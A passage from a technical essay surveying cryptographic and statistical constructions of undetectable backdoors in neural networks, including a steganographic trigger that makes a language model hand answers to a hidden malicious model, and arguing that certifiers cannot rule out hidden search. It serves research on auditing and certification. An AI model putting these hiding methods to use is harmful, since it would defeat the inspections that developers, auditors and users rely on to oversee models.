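A certifier could also reject any network that contains a signature check, but this might rule out legitimate networks. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025), the same kind of circuit runs beside image classifiers both as an attack and for legitimate purposes, such as proving who owns a network, authenticating its users and tracing leaked copies. If developers adopted these protections, a certifier would have to examine what each check controls.

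### Why further training may leave the gate intact

Training the classifier further on the bank's own data can leave the backdoor intact. Nobody without the key can produce an input that triggers the backdoor, so the bank's data will not contain one, and the signature check will reject every input in it. If the check ends in a ReLU or a threshold unit, small changes to the weights inside it don't change that result. The derivative of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to each of those weights is therefore zero. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to this derivative, so it updates the rest of the network but not the signature check.

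Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a much more general theorem. Given any network *N* of depth *d*, one can efficiently build a network *N′* of depth *d* + 1 that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss function. *N′* is only a constant factor larger than *N*.

The proof takes three copies of *N* and adds a final unit that computes their majority vote, outputting 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 3/2. If all three copies output 1, changing one weight can affect at most one copy, so the total stays at least 2 and the result is the same. If all three output 0, changing one weight can raise the total to at most 1, so the result is again the same. The final unit's threshold can also move anywhere between 0 and 3 without affecting a unanimous vote. Changing any single weight therefore has no effect on the output, so every derivative is zero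 and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

This protection is probably easy to break. Each derivative measures the effect of changing one weight, but changing weights in two copies at once can overturn the vote, so adding noise to all the weights might work where gradient descent fails. The proof also holds only if the copies output exactly 0 or 1. The protection is easy to notice too, because *N′* contains three identical copies and its loss would never change when the bank tried to fine-tune it. The plain signature gate is more worrying in practice, because the network around it trains normally and the bank sees nothing odd.

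### Why obfuscating the backdoored network is not enough

Since the gate is visible, an attacker might try to hide it by running the backdoored network through an indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) compiler. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that iO is too weak to give white-box undetectability. Its guarantee covers only programs that produce the same output on every input, and the backdoored classifier's output differs from the clean one's whenever the input contains a valid signature.

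Another problem is that the clean distribution contains whatever Train produces, and ordinary training does not produce obfuscated code, so a test that checks whether a network looks obfuscated would have a distinguishing advantage close to 1. Goldwasser and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who used obfuscation to build a model that fits its training data and mislabels everything else, yet is indistinguishable from a model that generalizes well. Both models are obfuscated programs, so the result does not apply to models that come straight from training.

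### Obfuscating the clean network too

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, solve the problem of the clean distribution by changing it to a distribution of obfuscated networks. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their networks before releasing them, to protect trade secrets and private training data. An honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it to a circuit, applies iO and converts the result back to a network.

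The conversions are approximate but can be very accurate. Converting a network to a circuit keeps only the first *k* binary digits of each input coordinate. If the network's output changes by at most *L* times the largest change in any coordinate, the error is at most *L*/2^*k*, which is about 0.00001 for *L* = 10 and *k* = 20. Converting a circuit back to a network is harder because a ReLU network's output varies continuously with its input, while binary digits jump. The converted network therefore evaluates the circuit at 2*n* + 1 slightly shifted copies of an *n*-coordinate input, most of which avoid the jumps, and outputs the median of the results.

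A dishonest developer follows the same pipeline but adds a gate and a payload to the circuit before obfuscating it. The trigger goes into the input's low-order bits, which can change with little effect on the input. In a 28-by-28 greyscale image, one bit per pixel gives 784 bits, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature.

The lock needs more than worst-case hardness to keep the backdoor undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a lock based on a logic puzzle fails, even though solving such puzzles is hard in the worst case. In this design, the backdoored network contains a solvable puzzle and the clean network contains an unsolvable one. For any particular solvable puzzle, there is a fast test with the solution already written into it, and that test detects the backdoor.

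A signature check alone doesn't work either. Every genuine verification key has valid signatures, so a circuit with this check always differs from the clean circuit on some input, and iO doesn't guarantee that the obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable. The proof needs a lock that looks the same whether or not any input can open it, and a pseudorandom generator provides one.

### The chain of indistinguishable steps

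Let *G* be a generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, *C* the clean circuit and *P* the payload, which can be any circuit of polynomial size. For a 256-bit string *r*, define a circuit *C*ᵣ that reads a candidate seed *u* and a signature from the low-order digits of its input. It runs *P* if *G*(*u*) = *r* and the signature on the rest of the input is valid. Otherwise it runs *C*.

The proof goes from the clean circuit to the backdoored one in two steps, applying iO to each of the three circuits below. In the table, *ε*₁ is the largest advantage an efficient test can have against iO, and *ε*₂ is the largest against the generator. Both are negligible if iO and the generator are secure.

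| Circuit before obfuscation | Can any input open the gate? | Largest advantage in telling it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| *C*, padded to the size of *C*ᵣ | It has no gate | |
| *C*ᵣ with *r* a random 256-bit string | No, except with probability at most 2^−128 | *ε*₁ + 2^−128 |
| *C*ᵣ with *r* = *G*(*s*) for a secret random seed *s* | Yes, with *s* and a valid signature | *ε*₂ |

A counting argument justifies moving from the padded clean circuit to one with a random *r*. The generator has at most 2^128 outputs, and there are 2^256 strings of 256 bits, so a random string has a seed with probability at most 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. If it has no seed, the gate never opens, and *C*ᵣ agrees with *C* on every input. Since the two circuits have the same size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

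Moving from a random *r* to *r* = *G*(*s*) relies on the generator being secure. If an efficient test could tell the two obfuscated circuits apart, anyone could use it to break the generator. Given a 256-bit string of unknown origin, they could build *C*ᵣ around it, obfuscate the result and run the test to learn whether the string came from the generator.

Adding the two bounds shows that no efficient test can tell the obfuscated clean circuit from the obfuscated backdoored one with an advantage above *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + 2^−128. The conversion back to a network is public and efficient, so any efficient test that could tell the networks apart could also be used to tell the circuits apart. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable relative to the honest pipeline.

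The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues needs two small repairs, which the version above includes. They leave the padding implicit, although iO requires circuits of equal size, and they sometimes write *G*(*r*) where the argument needs *r*.

The chain never uses the signature, which is there to make the backdoor non-replicable. The seed is the same for every triggered input, so anyone who saw one such input could copy the seed, but a signature is valid only for the input it was made for.

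The result holds for any fixed *C* and *P*, so a test can fail even when the tester knows both. The bank could have the original trained network in readable form and a copy of the payload it fears, and still be unable to tell whether the firm compiled an obfuscated network from the original alone or with the payload added. The proof also doesn't depend on what the payload computes, so *P* could be a search.

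Lockable obfuscation required honest developers to ship dummy boxes. Here they only have to ship obfuscated networks with enough padding. If honest networks were always compact, a certifier could tell that they had no room for a payload, so padding has to be normal practice too.

### Language models

Text has no low-order digits to adjust, so the trigger has to go somewhere else. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function that hides a string of bits in a prompt and a matching function that recovers them. For example, they suggest that the usual spelling of a word could stand for 0 and a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt with at least 128 suitable words.

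The rest of the construction is nearly the same. A language model reads and writes discrete units of text called tokens, so converting it to a circuit requires no rounding. The payload is a second, malicious language model. The gate recovers the hidden bits from the prompt, applies the generator and compares the result with the stored string. If they match, the malicious model answers instead of the honest one. The proof of undetectability follows the same chain of steps as before.

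This version has weaker guarantees for the attacker. It omits the signature because it is unclear which part of a prompt a signature should cover, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability for language models to future work. Anyone who obtains one triggered prompt and knows how to decode it can therefore reuse the seed. Their definition of a steganographic function also requires only that the hidden bits be recoverable, not that the altered prompt look natural, so the theorem guarantees that the backdoor is hidden in the network but not that the trigger is hidden in the text. If the malicious model is as large as the honest one, the clean circuit needs padding to at least twice its size.

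### Whether anyone would release such a network

No developer releases networks that look like the output of this pipeline. Companies publish a model's weights as arrays of numbers in a known architecture, whereas the pipeline turns the model into a scrambled circuit and then into a network that imitates the circuit's logic gates. iO is currently too slow to apply to a language model, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) both describe this route as impractical. A certifier can therefore reject every network that looks obfuscated without rejecting any honestly trained network in current use.

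Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions are purely theoretical but argue that there is real demand for obfuscation. Companies keep the weights of their best models secret, and Microsoft distributes Office as machine code rather than source code for similar reasons. If iO became practical, a company could publish a model that anyone could run but nobody could reverse-engineer. A regulator would then have to choose between allowing such models and requiring models that can be inspected, because an inspector could not find a backdoor of this kind in an obfuscated model. This is a good reason not to certify obfuscated networks, but it is not evidence that unobfuscated ones are hard to certify.

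It is an open question whether weaker tools than iO could achieve the same thing, or whether informal obfuscation would be enough in practice. For transformers, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that compiles cryptographic functions directly into the weights. No efficient attacker can trigger the resulting backdoors, even with white-box access, but they are not fully white-box undetectable. Much as with the signature gate, the certifier may see that something is there but cannot make it run. Without obfuscation, a backdoor can escape notice only in weights that already look random after honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues found two simple kinds of network where this is possible.

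## Backdoors hidden in random-looking weights

Some training methods never change part of the network. In random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, the hidden layer keeps its initial random weights, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden units into an answer. A dishonest trainer can therefore replace the hidden layer's weights with numbers that only look random.

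### A secret direction in the noise

Goldwasser and colleagues write the network's answer to an input *x* as

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the hidden units and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. If the input has *d* coordinates, each *g*ᵢ consists of *d* independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Each *b*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training then chooses the *w*ᵢ by any method for fitting a linear classifier, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

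The dishonest trainer draws the *g*ᵢ from a different distribution, which depends on a secret vector *s*. For every hidden unit, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. The secret vector is the key, and adding it to an input triggers the backdoor.

Adding *s* to the input shifts the cosine's argument by an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b* is 0.1 for some unit, so its value is cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. If ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is 3.5, the triggered input gives cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. Another unit may have −1.5 in place of 3.5, but its value changes sign too. Since every unit's value changes sign, so does the weighted sum, whatever weights the training chose. ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is only approximately a half-integer, so the proof also assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero on valid inputs.

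The disguise comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. The task is to distinguish two sources of pairs (*y*, *z*). In both, *y* is a vector of standard normal draws. One source makes *z* a random number between 0 and 1, while the other computes

*z* = *γ*⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where *u* is a secret direction of length 1, *γ* is at least 2√*d*, *e* is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. Bruna and colleagues proved that any efficient method for this task would also find approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt the problem by considering only those *y* for which *z* is close to one half. With *s* = *γu*, these are vectors whose product with *s* is close to a half-integer.

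The vectors lie in thin parallel slices, so the distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". For *d* = 100 and *γ* = 20, the slices are 1/20 apart. In every direction perpendicular to *s*, the vectors are exactly as random as honestly generated ones.

Anyone who knows *s* can recognize the backdoor immediately. For an honest *g*, the fractional part of ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is almost uniform, so it falls within 0.01 of one half about 2% of the time. The chance that 100 honest units all do so is about 10^−170. The honest and backdoored distributions are therefore statistically far apart, like random strings and the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. The difference is hidden only because *s* is hard to find.

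Honest and backdoored training differ only in how the trainer draws the hidden weights. If an efficient test could detect the backdoor, it could also solve the supposedly hard problem of telling how a given set of vectors was drawn. One would use the vectors as hidden weights, train the rest of the network and run the test. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the tester also has the training data.

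The trainer tampers only with the random numbers. In the bank example, the bank could specify the data and the algorithm, demand a cryptographic proof that the firm followed both, and still receive a backdoored classifier unless it also controlled the random numbers.

The trigger can be fairly small. Goldwasser and colleagues confine the secret to a random subset of the coordinates and fill the rest with ordinary noise. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, the key could change 100 of them and have length 20. Confining the secret to fewer coordinates makes the trigger smaller, but the underlying hard problem then has fewer dimensions and is presumably easier to solve.

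Unlike the signature gate, this backdoor is easy to replicate. Anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get *s*, and can then trigger any input. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive training of the hidden layer. In most networks, gradient descent changes all of the initial random weights. They call the construction a proof of concept.

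### Random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. Hiding this backdoor relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). In the detection version of this problem, a tester receives a collection of random vectors and must decide whether all their coordinates are independent standard normal draws or the vectors have extra variance along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The difference is easy to detect with enough vectors or enough extra variance. Below a certain level, no known efficient method detects it, although a slow search through all possible directions might.

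The evidence that sparse PCA is hard in this range comes from another problem, planted clique. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether to connect each pair among *n* points, and then some *k* of the points are secretly connected to one another. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can detect the added connections when *k* is well below √*n*. An efficient method for sparse PCA in the hard range would provide a way to detect them.

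In the backdoored network, the hidden weights have extra variance along a secret sparse direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input pushes some units up and others down, more than an equal step in another direction would. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, so a wider spread raises the average output. If a unit's input is normal with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, its average output is about 0.4*σ*. The keyholder can therefore raise the network's output on chosen inputs, whereas someone with the Fourier-feature key can reverse the answer in either direction.

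### Hiding a backdoor even from slow tests

Both of these constructions have only one hidden layer, and a slow enough test would detect them. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa removed both limits for a particular class of deep networks, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix *A* of standard normal draws that training never changes. The matrix has *m* rows and *n* columns, with *m* smaller than *n*, so it compresses *n* numbers into *m*.
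- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first constraint follows established practice, because random compression roughly preserves the distances between data points. The second is more restrictive, because no layer after the first can compress its input. This rules out an ordinary classifier that ends by reducing hundreds of numbers to ten class scores. Networks that produce embeddings, lists of numbers in which similar inputs lie close together, can still qualify.

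The secret is a vector *z* of *n* entries, each 1 or −1, for which *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*, *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, which is nearly *Ax*. The network therefore gives almost the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*, though they differ in every coordinate. This is the reverse of a typical adversarial example, where nearby inputs get different answers. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such collisions to cause false or missed matches in a sensitive system.

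A counting argument shows that honest matrices contain such vectors too. For a fixed *z*, each entry of *Az* has a standard deviation of √*n* and lies within *κ*√*n* of zero with probability about 0.8*κ* when *κ* is small. All *m* entries do so with probability (0.8*κ*)^*m*. There are 2^*n* choices of *z*, so the expected number that keep every entry within this bound is 2^*n* × (0.8*κ*)^*m*, which reaches 1 when *κ* is about 1.25 × 2^(−*n*/*m*). An honest matrix therefore very probably has some *z* that makes *Az* smaller than usual by a factor of roughly 2^(*n*/*m*).

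The dishonest trainer fixes *z* first and draws a matrix for which *Az* is that small. Some matrices have more suitable vectors than others, and planting is more likely to produce those matrices than honest training is. The two distributions would be identical if every matrix had the same number of suitable vectors. If only two matrices existed, one with a single suitable vector and the other with three, honest training would pick each half the time, while planting would pick the second three quarters of the time, so a test could reach an advantage of 0.25.

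For large random matrices, the number of suitable vectors varies much less relative to its average. The total variation distance is the best advantage any test can achieve, however long it runs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this distance is of order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. This part of the result needs no cryptographic assumption.

### A numerical example

A greyscale image of a million pixels has *n* = 1,000,000. Compressing it to *m* = 10,000 numbers gives √(*m*/*n*) = 0.1. The logarithmic factor in the proof, √(ln(*n*/*m*)), is about 2.1, which raises the figure to 0.21. Compressing to *m* = 100 gives 0.01, or 0.03 with the logarithmic factor. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so these figures are only a rough guide to the distance.

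These advantages are small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a fast test can achieve part of them. The test adds up the squares of all the entries in the matrix. With *m* = 10,000, an honest matrix has an expected total of 10^10 and a standard deviation of about 141,000. In a planted matrix, each row has almost no component along *z*, which lowers the expected total by 1 per row, or 10,000 altogether. This shift of only 0.07 standard deviations gives an advantage of about 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues use this test to prove that their bound is tight apart from the logarithmic factor.

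The theorem concerns a tester who has one network. If one trainer released many networks, the small differences could add up. Someone with 800 networks, each with its own secret, could combine the totals and see a shift of about two standard deviations.

### What the key is worth

To measure the advantage the key gives, Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as a ratio. Its numerator is the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve with different inputs. Its denominator is the largest distance that the keyholder ever gets between the outputs for *x* and *x* + *z*. A strength above 1 means that the keyholder can do something no efficient outsider can. If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, the strength is at least of order

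2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × *β*),

again up to logarithmic factors, where *β* measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the example with *m* = 10,000, the numerator is about 10^30 and √(*nm*) is 10^5, so the guaranteed strength is about 10^25/*β*. Depth can use this up quickly. The activation function in these networks is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. With the usual multiplier of 0.01, each layer can increase *β* by a factor of 100, and twelve layers would reduce the guarantee to about 10.

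Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, with *n* = 784 and *m* = 256. A linear classifier using the network's embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. Adding a scaled-up version of the secret to a picture of an ankle boot changed its embedding much less than replacing the picture with one of another boot.

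The theorem guarantees little for a demonstration this small. At these sizes 2^(*n*/*m*) is about 8 and √(*nm*) is 448, so, ignoring the unspecified constants, the guaranteed strength is about 0.02 even before dividing by *β*. √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, which is too large to show that the backdoor is undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and leave the actual statistical distance for later work.

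A second experiment measured strength directly, using a single layer with *n* = 100 and *m* of 10, 20 or 30. The planted vectors gave *Az* a length of about 2 or 3 × 10^−10. The best of three algorithms that searched without the key reached between 0.03 and 0.13, which is hundreds of millions of times larger. However, the experiment made *Az* far smaller than an honest matrix of that size would allow, so a slow search through all 2^100 sign vectors would reveal the planting. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer applies, but suggest that the matrices may still be computationally indistinguishable from honest ones. Their evidence is that every row of one planted matrix passed a standard normality test, which is a weak check.

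The counting argument implies that honest networks in this class also contain colliding inputs, and under the lattice assumption no efficient algorithm can find them. A certifier required to rule out such inputs would have to reject almost every network in the class, even those from honest trainers. Planting mainly changes whether someone knows a collision, and inspecting the weights could not reveal whether anyone does. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that planting could even be useful, since a trainer could reveal *z* to prove who made the network.

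Their definition also shows a weakness in the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor, whose strength is less than 1. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that an efficient attacker without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than those made with the key. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their triggers need much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples, but did not analyse what an attacker without the key could achieve on these networks.

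A rough calculation makes the weakness plausible. The key has a length of at least 2, but a random step of length 1 shifts the phase of a typical cosine by about a full turn. This scrambles the features, so a few random attempts might well change the answer. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the bank in the earlier example would have a classifier that anyone could fool, even if the trainer were honest.

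### Pre-trained image classifiers

None of these results covers a network whose weights all come from training. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues attempted to backdoor such a network in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026). They start from a trained image classifier and change only the final fully connected layers, which turn the network's internal description of an image into a class. The altered classifier assigns images with a faint trigger pattern to a class the attacker chose. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, from the same month, also targets modern classifiers, though Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence of robustness to defences as empirical.

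A finished network has one fixed set of weights, so there is no obvious distribution of clean networks to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding Gaussian noise to some columns of the final layers. The backdoored network has the same noise plus a random multiple of a secret sparse direction in each of those columns. These match the two cases of sparse PCA, in which vectors are either pure noise or noise plus random multiples of a hidden sparse direction. Scaling the vectors from a sparse PCA problem and adding them to the original columns therefore produces a noisy clean network in the first case and a backdoored one in the second. Any efficient test that could distinguish the networks would also solve the sparse PCA problem.

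The guarantee is weaker than usual in cryptography. By the theorem, every efficient test's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no rate because the planted clique conjecture gives none. Known subexponential-time algorithms for sparse PCA also rule out a negligible advantage in the strict sense.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on the image datasets CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The figures below are averages over ten runs.

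| Dataset | Architecture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Triggered images sent to the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
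| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack is most convincing on the vision transformer, which lost 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The other two architectures lost 5.9 to 9.1 points. The attack's success rate on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

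Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing the backdoored networks from the noisy clean ones. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.14, FeatureRE 0.01 and UNICORN 0.21. The advantage is the absolute difference between the rates at which a detector flagged the two kinds of network. Each rate was measured on only ten networks, so even a useless detector would usually score above zero, and one that flagged 30% of all networks at random would average about 0.16. FeatureRE flagged either every network or none in eight of the nine settings, which suggests that it was not working rather than that the backdoor was well hidden. UNICORN, however, reached 0.5 in two settings.

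### Whether noisy weights are a fair comparison

The clean distribution in this theorem includes added noise, but developers release trained weights without it. Choudhary and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a sound detector must give the same verdict on two networks that classify every input alike. In all nine settings, the noisy network's accuracy was within 0.24 points of the original's, and the two networks agreed on between 97.2% and nearly 100% of test images. Choudhary and colleagues argue that if a detector has to accept the original, it also has to accept the noisy version, and then it can't reliably reject the backdoored one.

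This argument is good for a detector that must never reject a clean network. A certifier, however, may decline to certify a clean network, so it could require weights exactly as training left them. If the original weights are public, it can enforce this by comparing them with the submitted ones. Otherwise, it would have to recognize the added noise from the weights alone, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is easy or hard. Adding noise is far less of a burden on honest developers than obfuscating their networks would be, so it could conceivably become normal practice, but the result depends on that happening.

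A more basic problem with the experiments is that their backdoors do not appear to be well hidden even among noisy networks. For ResNet-18 on traffic signs, the noisy clean networks averaged 94.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 87.4% with a standard deviation of 3.3. If both distributions are roughly normal, rejecting anything below 93% would catch about 95% of the backdoored networks and almost none of the clean ones. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the theorem implies that its advantage must vanish in wide enough networks, but in this network it is close to 1.

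The reason seems to be the strength of the hidden signal. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the theorem requires the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's variance to be much smaller than about 17. The reported ratios for that architecture start at about 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues argue only that the ratio grows no faster than the theorem allows as layers get wider, which does not limit its size at any particular width.

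Anyone who had the original weights could easily find signals this strong by measuring how far the columns moved. In units of the noise variance, noise alone changes a column of 512 weights by a squared length of about 512, plus or minus 32. At the reported ratios, the backdoor adds at least 9,200 on average. The proof is meant to cover such testers. A weaker signal could satisfy the theorem, but nobody has shown that the attack would still work with one. The experiments are therefore evidence that three existing detectors miss this backdoor, not that every efficient test would.

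### How the constructions compare

Of the constructions so far, only the one that obfuscates both honest and backdoored networks is proved to hide an arbitrary program from a tester with white-box access. Each backdoor in random-looking weights changes the output in one particular way.

| Network class | Kind of undetectability | Assumption | What the hidden function can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, with a signature check added | Black-box only | One-way functions exist | Set the answer on any input |
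| Any network that honest developers also obfuscate | White-box, against efficient tests | Secure indistinguishability obfuscation and pseudorandom generators | Run any payload of polynomial size |
| One hidden layer of random Fourier features | White-box, against efficient tests | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | Reverse the answer on any input |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | White-box, against efficient tests | Sparse PCA is hard | Raise the output on chosen inputs |
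| Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, bi-Lipschitz later layers and whole-number inputs | White-box, against all tests, with an advantage of order √(*m*/*n*) up to logarithmic factors | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for strength | Make two very different inputs give almost the same output |
| Pre-trained image classifiers with noise added to the final layers | White-box, against efficient tests, as width grows | Sparse PCA is hard | Send triggered images to one chosen class |

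## From undetectable backdoors to uncertifiable search

A search is a program, so someone could hide one in the obfuscated pipeline that Kalavasis and colleagues describe. If no efficient test can detect the hidden search, it seems that no efficient certifier can guarantee that a network contains no search. Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about certifying robustness to adversarial examples. Neither group discusses search, so extending their theorems to it requires further inferences, and the resulting argument holds only under six conditions.

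### A certifier is a test

A certifier reads a network and answers "accept" or "decline". That makes it a test in the cryptographic sense, and undetectability limits every efficient test at once. Let *q*₀ be the probability that the certifier accepts a network from the clean distribution, and *q*₁ the probability that it accepts a network in which someone has planted something. If no efficient test has a distinguishing advantage above *δ*, then

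*q*₁ ≥ *q*₀ − *δ*.

A certifier that broke this bound would itself be the detector that the theorem rules out.

Suppose a certifier accepts 90% of clean networks and *δ* is 0.001. It must then accept at least 89.9% of the planted ones. If someone thought a network was equally likely to be clean or planted, then after seeing it accepted they would put the chance that it was planted at 0.899/1.799 or more, which is at least 49.97%. Acceptance is therefore almost no evidence that the network is clean.

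How the certifier works makes no difference, as long as it runs in polynomial time. It could be an interpretability tool, a classifier trained on thousands of example networks or a team of AI agents. Combining the results of many certifiers doesn't help, because the combination is also a polynomial-time certifier.

The bound also applies to a certifier that never accepts a planted network. In that case *q*₁ is zero, so *q*₀ is at most *δ*. If *δ* were 0.001, the certifier could accept up to one clean network in a thousand, and every acceptance would be reliable. But in the obfuscated pipeline *δ* is *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + 2^−128, where *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are the largest advantages against the obfuscator and the pseudorandom generator. If each were 2^−100, the certifier could accept at most 1.6 clean networks in every 10^30.

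All of this follows directly from the definition of undetectability that Goldwasser and colleagues gave. It concerns clean and planted networks, though, and it becomes a result about search only if six things are true:

1. The clean networks contain no search.
2. The planted networks do contain one.
3. The two distributions are close only computationally, and a slow enough test could separate them.
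4. The certifier is efficient and sees only the weights.
5. The certifier has to accept networks from that particular clean distribution.
6. A search that lies dormant counts as a search.

### Whether the clean networks are free of search

In the backdoor literature, a clean network is one that nobody has tampered with. It may contain anything that honest training produces, including a search.

A network also counts as backdoored only in relation to a clean one, and neither need have any feature that shows which is which. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. If an attacker moves the 1 from one random input to another, nobody can tell from the two functions which was the original. Whether a network contains a search, however, depends on that network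 alone. An undetectability theorem therefore has no bearing on search without a separate guarantee that the clean networks contain no search and the backdoored ones do.

Kalavasis and colleagues' proof works for any fixed circuit *C*, so we can easily guarantee this for the clean networks. We can choose *C* to be the heater controller that reads its answers from a table, with extra room in its input for a seed and a signature, which the table ignores. The clean network is then a padded and obfuscated table. It counts as free of search as long as no search program compiles to exactly the same code.

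If *C* came from ordinary training instead, we would be assuming that it contains no search, which is what the certifier is supposed to find out. The theorem would still show that the certifier's verdict hardly depends on whether someone added a payload. But if *C* already contained a search, the clean and planted networks would both contain one, and a certifier that refused to certify either would be right.

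The pipeline itself could also add something that counts as a search. For continuous inputs, the conversion from a circuit back to a network ends by sorting several candidate answers and outputting the median. A loose definition of search might include this step, and then every clean network would contain a search, even with nothing planted in it. A stricter definition would exclude it, because the median is not chosen for being better than the other candidates. The conversion needs no median for language models or the heater controller, because their inputs are discrete.

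### Whether the hidden part can be a search

The payload in the obfuscated pipeline can be any polynomial-size circuit, including one that scores all eight heater settings and picks the best. Kalavasis and colleagues' classifiers use a much simpler payload, which outputs a constant that the attacker chose. The possibility of using a search instead is an inference from their theorem, but it needs no new mathematics.

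Hiding a large search would take many gates, because a circuit has no loops and a payload that checks candidates one by one needs separate gates for each. Scoring a million plans at 10,000 gates each would take 10^10 gates. The search would stay hidden only if honest developers padded their own networks by the same amount.

Lockable obfuscation can also hide a search if honest networks normally carry inert locked boxes, but a signature gate without obfuscation cannot.

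The backdoors in random-looking weights, by contrast, have no payload and do not add a search. Honest and backdoored random Fourier feature networks carry out the same sequence of operations with different numbers, so either both search or neither does. Even if reporting the sign of a sum counts as a search because it chooses between two options, the honest network does it too.

The same is true of the deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, where the secret makes two very different inputs give almost the same output. An attacker could try to use such a secret to trigger a separate search routine. That might hide how to trigger the routine, but the routine itself would be in the weights, where a certifier could find it.

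Nobody has shown that a search cannot be hidden in random-looking weights. Bogdanov and colleagues list as an open question whether a dishonest trainer could have other or stronger forms of control than collisions. Until someone answers that question, the argument against certifying the absence of search depends on obfuscation.

### Why statistical closeness cannot hide a search

Statistical undetectability makes the argument fail, even though it defeats slow tests as well as fast ones.

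Any precise definition of "contains search" divides all possible networks into those that contain one and those that don't. Let *P* and *Q* be the clean and planted distributions, and let *S* be the set of networks that contain a search. Checking whether a network belongs to *S* is a test, though perhaps a very slow one, so its advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance:

|*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)| ≤ total variation distance.

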